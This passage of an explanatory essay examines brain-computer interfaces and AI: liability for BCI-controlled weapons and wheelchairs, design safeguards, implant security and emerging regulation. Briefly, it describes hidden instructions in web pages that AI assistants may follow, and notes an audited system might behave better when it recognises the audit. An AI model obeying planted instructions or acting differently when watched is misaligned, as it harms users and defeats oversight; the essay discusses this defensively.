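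A conscious command can be nominal too, for example if software has already chosen what the soldier sees. Mitt Regan thinks the debate has concentrated too much on the final moments of targeting (his article is summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War*, 2026). People and AI tools interact at several earlier stages, and the outcome depends on all of them. Earlier decisions also matter under the tracing condition. If the faster gun killed the man who shot the wolf, the soldier would have had no guilty mind, but a commander who knew that the soldier could not veto a shot might well be responsible for using the gun. In *Neurotechnology & the law*, Lloyd and Lambert (2026) see profound gaps in military law in this area, including in command responsibility. A commander's responsibility would be hard to establish if nobody had told them how the system worked.

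The law protects soldiers who have surrendered, as long as they commit no hostile act. But the captors of a soldier with an implant might not know whether he could still fire a distant weapon by thought, and disabling the implant might injure his brain.

Some armies may remove the human altogether. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in Ukraine two years earlier, probably the first such deaths, and that machines of this kind killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. It argues that laws written for human decisions do not fit these machines. A court can at least question the operator of a brain-controlled weapon, but having an operator helps little if that person could not have stopped the shot.

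### Whether greater ability brings stricter duties

An augmented person might be able to prevent harm that others could not. Suppose Nora's implant also gave her a view from cameras behind the chair and let her react in a tenth of a second. She might then be careless if she failed to avoid the man, even though an ordinary person in her place might only be unlucky.

The law already works this way to some extent. Courts expect a surgeon to operate with a surgeon's skill. In the United States, the American Law Institute's summary of accident law also lists unusual skill or knowledge among the circumstances to consider when judging whether someone took reasonable care. Better foresight can also turn what would otherwise be an accident into a crime, because recklessness usually means consciously taking an unreasonable risk.

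Augmented people would not necessarily have to help everyone they can. English law rarely requires people to rescue strangers, whereas German law makes it an offence not to help in an emergency when help is necessary and can reasonably be expected. Under a rule like Germany's, greater ability automatically creates more duties. If an implant let someone notice 50 emergencies a day, even a modest duty to help could take over her life, so there would have to be a limit on what could reasonably be expected of her.

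Stricter duties should also depend on what a person can reliably do at the time. If Nora's rear cameras fail without warning, she is no more to blame than anyone else who cannot see behind them, but she may be if she ignored a week of low-battery warnings. Since no BCI has yet shown robust augmentation in real use, a court should not assume from an advertisement that a user has extraordinary powers. AI assistants already raise this question in practice, since a lawyer who can use one to check 100 citations in a minute has less excuse for filing false ones.

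### Answering to people who cannot follow the reasons

Suppose an augmented Nora admits that she steered into the man on purpose. She says she calculated in a fraction of a second that on any other course she would have knocked a child down an escalator. Many legal systems excuse a lesser harm that was necessary to prevent a greater one, but the court has to judge whether her choice was reasonable, and nobody there can follow the calculation. If the judges take her word for it, other augmented people could excuse any injury with a similar claim, but if they ignore it, they may punish her for saving a child.

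They may not need to follow the calculation. They can check the facts it depended on: whether there was a child, how close the escalator was and how fast the chair was moving. They can also consider her record. If she had written down 200 predictions about moving crowds and 190 had come true, her claim would deserve more weight. The record would show that she was good at predicting, but not that she was being honest about this case.

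Compensation is simpler than punishment. Under strict liability, the man only has to show that Nora's chair injured him, so she can compensate him without anyone having to understand her reasons. Punishment depends much more on those reasons, because a court has to decide what she intended and whether she had an excuse.

When there is time, someone who claims to understand more than others should give her reasons in a form they can check before she acts. An augmented official who wants to close a hospital, for example, has months to do this. If she cannot make her case to anyone outside her small group, she should have no more authority to impose risks on other people than an ordinary official would. This limit would prevent some decisions that seemed right only to the person making them, though the public would also lose some good decisions that could not be explained.

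## Safeguards and rules for augmentation

Courts mostly act after an injury, but designers and regulators can act earlier. What they should do depends on the failure they want to prevent. Engineers cannot yet test safeguards on people with augmenting implants, so the case for these safeguards relies on evidence from patients' devices and other machines, and on arithmetic. AI assistants already need some of the same protections.

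### Off switches, limits and logs

An off switch should not depend on the software it has to stop. If Nora can stop her wheelchair only with a mental command, a decoder that misreads her steering may also misread the command to stop. A switch she works with her jaw would give her a second way to stop that doesn't rely on the decoder. If each method fails once in 20 attempts and the failures are unrelated, both will fail together once in 400 attempts, but if both signals pass through the same faulty software, they could fail together as often as once in 20.

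Switching a device off also has to be safe. Although a wheelchair can usually just stop, a brain stimulator often can't, because some people with Parkinson's disease become dangerously ill when stimulation ends suddenly. Their off switch should lower the current gradually or return the device to a fixed setting that the patient and doctor have agreed on.

Train drivers have to keep pressing a pedal or handle, and the train brakes if they let go. A device controlled through a BCI could likewise move only while the BCI detects that the user wants it to. This would protect someone who faints, but decoders are unreliable. If the BCI checked once a second and missed the signal once in 1,000 checks, the device would stop by mistake an average of 3.6 times an hour.

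Designers can also limit how far the machine may override the person. In the weighted average used for shared control, if the machine's weight, α, stays below 0.5, a user who commands full speed always sets the direction, even when the machine commands full speed the opposite way. This cap gives the least protection to people with the weakest signals. If α is 0.4 and the user's signal reaches only half strength, the result is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4, or −0.1, and the movement follows the machine's direction.

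A stricter limit would let the machine slow a movement but never start or redirect one:

$$u = s\,u_{\text{person}}, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

The software could then brake for a toddler, but it could not swerve to avoid a step that wasn't there. It also could not steer around a real hole or correct a decoder that had misread the user. Braking alone is probably better in a crowd, where a sudden swerve can injure someone. A robotic arm that feeds someone may need more freedom if the user's signal is very noisy.

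Engineers could test any such limit by deliberately giving the machine the wrong goal. If the user still gets the result they want in all 30 trials, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 per cent takes about 300 trials without a failure. They would have to repeat the test periodically and after large updates, because the user and the decoder both keep learning.

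The log of Nora's accident showed a turn but not its cause. A better log would store the decoder's output and confidence, the machine's own command, the weight given to each, any stimulation and the final movement. It could also keep the original brain signal for a short time. A grid of 64 electrodes, each sampled 30,000 times a second at two bytes a sample, produces about 330 gigabytes a day but only about 115 megabytes in 30 seconds. The device could hold only the most recent 30 seconds of signal and save them after a collision, much as event recorders in cars do.

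A recording like that might reveal a passing thought, so Nora should be able to see it and decide who else does. Implant users have begun to ask for this. In November 2026 a group of them, the BCI Pioneers Coalition, published *OUR BCI* (2026), which makes research recommendations in 13 areas. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), they want access to their own brain data at any time and the freedom to share it with their doctors regardless of a trial's confidentiality agreement.

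### Leaving a device and keeping it

Reversibility usually means that a user can stop using a device and return to roughly their earlier state. People who come to depend on a device also need protection against losing it, because someone else may end their use of it.

Patients have already lost their implants, or support for them, when companies got into financial trouble. The American company Second Sight made retinal implants that gave more than 350 blind people some artificial vision. It stopped making them in 2019 and nearly went out of business in 2020, which left users with no reliable source of repairs. In Australia, Rita Leggett had an implant that warned her of epileptic seizures. She wanted to keep it, but the company behind the trial ran out of money and surgeons took it out.

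The coalition wants researchers to maintain implants for a reasonable period after a trial. Its co-founder Ian Burkhart had 96 electrodes in his brain for seven and a half years, so "reasonable" could mean a long time. A company that goes bankrupt may be unable to keep a promise of maintenance. Regulators could require makers to set aside money for repairs and removal before they implant anything, and to deposit the software with a third party who could maintain it.

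Tu proposes that doctors follow each implant from a baseline before surgery to the end of its use, and that they record the loss of functions that people have come to depend on. The baseline would be especially useful for augmentation, because without it nobody could later show how much a person's abilities or judgement had changed.

People can easily stop using an AI assistant, but by then they may be somewhat out of practice at working without it. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because it feared that constant use of the autopilot was weakening their skills. Employers could similarly have staff who rely on AI do some of their work without it, though that work would be slower.

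### Interference from outside

Someone who broke into an implant's software might copy its recordings, change its settings or stop it working. The clearest warnings come from heart implants. In 2017 the FDA announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States because someone nearby could have changed how they worked. The agency knew of no patient who had been harmed.

The main defences are already used in other computers. The implant should accept instructions only from equipment that proves its identity, encrypt what it transmits, and reject any update without the maker's digital signature. A stimulator should also have a current limit built into its circuits that no software can raise. Its essential functions should work without an internet connection.

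Strong access controls can be dangerous in an emergency, when a hospital that has never seen the patient may need to adjust the device. One compromise is to give emergency access only to equipment held against the skin, and to record every use. This makes remote attacks much harder while still giving a doctor at the bedside access.

Since 2023, American law has required makers of connected medical devices to show the FDA how they will find and fix security flaws. Such planning matters more for implants than for phones, because a person may carry the same implant for a decade while attackers' tools improve. A headband sold for concentration, with no medical claim, will often fall outside such rules.

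AI assistants read web pages and emails written by strangers, who can hide instructions in them that the assistant may follow. Developers try to limit what an assistant can do after reading untrusted text, and to make it ask before it spends money or sends a message. If an assistant could also adjust its user's implant, a hidden instruction might change how the implant affects the brain, so designers have good reason to keep assistants separate from implants.

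### A duty of loyalty

A system's maker controls its updates, so it does not have to break in. Bhattacharjee and colleagues would therefore place fiduciary duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality on AI that interprets brain signals and acts on them. Doctors and lawyers owe such duties because their clients reveal a great deal to them and cannot easily check their work. Developers would build the duties into the system through training and a "guardian model", backed by legislation, oversight bodies and changes to company governance.

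A duty can be enforced only if breaches can be detected. To test loyalty, auditors could give a copy of the system the same recorded signals twice, changing only which company would profit from the user's choice. A loyal system should respond the same way both times. This test needs no human subjects, but it requires access to the system and would miss influence that builds up over months of feedback. A system able to recognise the audit might also behave better during it.

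The alternative is to experiment on users who have agreed to take part. Auditors would randomly assign people to a version of the system with a commercial interest or one without, and compare what they choose. If half of people normally pick a product, detecting a shift of 5 percentage points with 80 per cent reliability takes about 1,600 people in each group, and a shift of 1 point takes about 39,000. A company with millions of assistant users could easily run a trial that large, but far too few people have brain-reading implants to run one on them.

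Confidentiality is easier to test. Auditors could give an outsider everything the device transmits and see whether the outsider can identify or diagnose its user. Even a device with a narrow purpose can expose its user in this way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe BrainLM, a model trained on 6,700 hours of brain scans, which can predict a person's age, anxiety and post-traumatic stress without further training for those tasks. Engineers can test care much as they test ordinary product safety, by measuring errors across different groups of users.

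Loyalty also needs a definition before anyone can test it. If it means serving the user's best interests, a device could make its user go to the gym against their wishes and still count as loyal. If it means following the user's wishes, it is unclear which of the Dutch patient's two sets of wishes the stimulator should have followed. Human fiduciaries handle this problem partly by following procedural rules. A lawyer has to follow the client's decisions about aims, disclose conflicts of interest and withdraw if she cannot serve the client properly. A machine could follow similar rules, and auditors could check its compliance more easily than its judgment of anyone's interests.

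A perfectly loyal device might help its user to hurt someone. The loyalty of human fiduciaries has limits in such cases. American lawyers may generally reveal a confidence to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, and in 1976 California's highest court held that a therapist may have to protect a person whom a patient has threatened. An implant with a similar duty would report on its user from inside the user's head, and it could mistake a passing thought for a plan. A duty to refuse clearly harmful commands, without reporting them, would be less intrusive and easier to defend.

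### From treatment to augmentation

RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations released *Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces* on 2 November 2026. The 55-page report contains the fullest set of recommendations so far for healthy users. According to Nexithon Technologies, the interviewees came from Germany, the United States, Britain, Sweden and Spain, and the workshop took place in Brussels in June. One of the seven scenarios concerned a neurosurgeon recovering from a stroke, and another concerned a classroom of students wearing headbands.

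The report places uses of BCIs along a continuum from treatment through restoration, assistance and optimisation to augmentation. The same headset can move along this continuum as its purpose, user and setting change. A device that helps the neurosurgeon regain a steady hand after her stroke restores a function. If she keeps using it after she recovers and her hand becomes steadier than it ever was, it augments her. Rules based on the type of device treat both uses the same. To tell them apart, a regulator would need a record of how steady her hand was before the stroke.

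The report therefore proposes to judge each use by which ability it affects, who benefits, who bears the risk and whether people can really refuse. It makes nine recommendations:

1. Regulate by use case.
2. Protect the right to refuse.
3. Address equity early.
4. Protect neural data.
5. Promote reversibility.
6. Require accountability throughout a device's life.
7. Coordinate regulators nationally and internationally.
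8. Monitor technical and market signals.
9. Consider social acceptability.

It also finds three problems that no current framework covers: coercion in competitive settings, the governance of neural data, and accountability throughout a device's life. Coercion is the hardest to regulate because people can be coerced without being ordered to do anything. For example, an employer can truthfully tell workers that a headband is optional, but they may still feel they have to wear it if they know that those who do get promoted.

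Nexithon objects that the report addresses a kind of product nobody sells, while companies already test BCIs that monitor fatigue in aviation and mining. The complaint is fair as a matter of emphasis, but the recommendations on refusal, data and accountability would also apply to fatigue monitors. A bigger limitation is that the three gaps don't cover a user who no longer directs the device. Reversibility would help such a user only if they still wanted a reversal.

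### What the rules bind

*The brain-computer interface* (Becht, 2020), a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, warned that access to the brain could "subvert free will". *The Confluence of Brain and Machine May Require Multi-Sectoral Regulation* (RAND, 2023) said that many policymakers had still not grasped the need for comprehensive rules. Since then, governments and international bodies have written a good deal on the subject, most of it advisory.

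The broadest framework is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO's 194 member states adopted in November 2025. It covers brain data and other data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements. Under the Recommendation, neurotechnology at work should be strictly voluntary, and workers should share in the decision to introduce it. Healthy children should not use it to improve their performance. Member states should also ban enhancement that undermines dignity, identity or equal opportunity, as well as direct or indirect pressure to use enhancement, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but it may influence later laws.

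The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted the first international standard on neurotechnology in 2019, also as a recommendation. Its later working paper, *Brain‑computer interfaces and the governance system*, found few rules specific to BCIs and favoured voluntary guidance, technical standards, company self-governance and public participation. LaCasse, in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, describes an October 2026 OECD paper on neural data as the joint work of two groups, one made up mostly of data protection and privacy specialists and the other mostly of neurotechnology experts.

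Besides addressing the decoding of brain activity, the UN Secretary-General's August 2026 report on justice systems recommends a ban on the compulsory use of devices that alter it, according to Inside BCI. Under such a ban, a court could not order an offender to wear a stimulator that made him calmer. The report also warns that police might obtain brain data from consumer headsets.

European law binds companies but has few rules written for the brain. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards an EU Neurotechnology Strategy* explains that wellness products escape the Medical Devices Regulation if their makers avoid medical claims, and that brain data outside medicine may not get the extra protection that EU privacy law gives health data. However, Nexithon notes that any device that stimulates the brain through the skull needs a full independent review in the EU, even if it has no medical purpose.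 This rule covers devices that use electric currents or magnetic fields, so a sleep headband that reads brain activity and responds with sound probably falls outside it.

The EU's AI Act bans AI that uses manipulative techniques, or techniques people are unaware of, to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, and its preamble mentions brain-machine interfaces. The Act also requires makers of high-risk AI, which includes the AI in many medical devices, to let a human overseer understand its limits, override it and stop it. The EU is phasing in this requirement.

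The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, argues in *Governing neuro-AI* (September 2026) that privacy rules for individuals are too narrow, because whole systems of devices, models and cloud services could shape people's thinking through continuous feedback. It acknowledges that many of these capabilities are still unevenly developed. *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists the group's five recommendations, which the Commission does not have to follow. They include stronger protection for brain data and for conclusions drawn from it, protection against "disproportionate control", and a review of whether existing EU law is adequate.

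Some places have gone further and passed binding laws. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and two years later its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. From 1 January 2027, California's AB 1883 will bar employers from using AI surveillance tools that infer workers' emotions or collect their neural data. The law covers public and private employers and sets penalties of up to $500 per violation, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *California passes AB 1883 targeting AI workplace surveillance*. Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026) lists exemptions for work under federal law or contracts and for some aircraft developers.

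Accounts differ on whether the ban exempts safety uses. Nexithon describes such an exemption, while the law firm Barnes & Thornburg says employers may monitor safety with tools that the ban does not cover. A haulage company could require its drivers to wear fatigue headbands under the first reading but not the second.

### Who directs the system, and who else is at risk

These texts mostly protect a user's data and consent. They do less to establish whether the user still directs the system, but there are exceptions:

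| Rule or advice | Whom it binds | Closest it comes to the question of direction |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's Recommendation | Nobody | States should address closed loops, and schools should guard against dependency and loss of skill |
| EU AI Act | Makers and many users of high-risk AI | An overseer must be able to override the system and stop it |
| UN Secretary-General's report | Nobody | Courts and prisons should not alter anyone's brain activity by force |
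| European Group on Ethics | Nobody | Governments should look at feedback that shapes thinking |
| California's AB 1883 | Employers | It limits monitoring only |

The AI Act is the strongest of these safeguards because it legally requires an off switch and a right to override. But it relies on an overseer who judges the system from outside, and an override does not help a user whom the device has made too content to want it. The Act's ban on manipulation might apply, but only if someone could show significant harm, which would be difficult because contentment is rarely seen as harm.

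Another new California law does not concern implants but is a better model in one respect. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that Senate Bill 947 stops employers from disciplining or dismissing workers based solely on an automated system's output. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information, which is a stricter test than approving it. Users who accept a chatbot's wrong answers almost as readily as its right ones would fail this test unless they checked other information. A similar rule for augmented officials or surgeons could require evidence that did not come through their own device.

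Third parties have less protection. EU device law requires that a medical device not endanger its users or, where relevant, other people, so it covers a wheelchair that hits someone because of a fault. If the wheelchair works properly and its user runs somebody down, criminal law applies, but only after the event. UNESCO's advice on equal opportunity protects unaugmented people from losing out to augmented people, not from being attacked by them.

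States regulate some dangerous abilities in advance. They test and license drivers and pilots, and take the licence away after serious misconduct. The RAND Europe approach could lead to something similar, because it considers who bears the risk of each use. Licensing augmented people now would be premature because no augmenting implant is available. A regulator could instead decide in advance what would trigger licensing, such as an independent test showing that a product gives healthy people abilities that could endanger others.

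Regulation of AI assistants cannot wait for that, and rules about brain data do little to protect their users. An assistant can change someone's judgement through conversation without using a sensor or collecting neural data, so California's ban on neural surveillance and Europe's review of brain stimulators would not apply to it. The AI Act's ban on manipulation could apply, as could a rule that judged products by their effect on users' decisions rather than by whether they interact directly with the brain.
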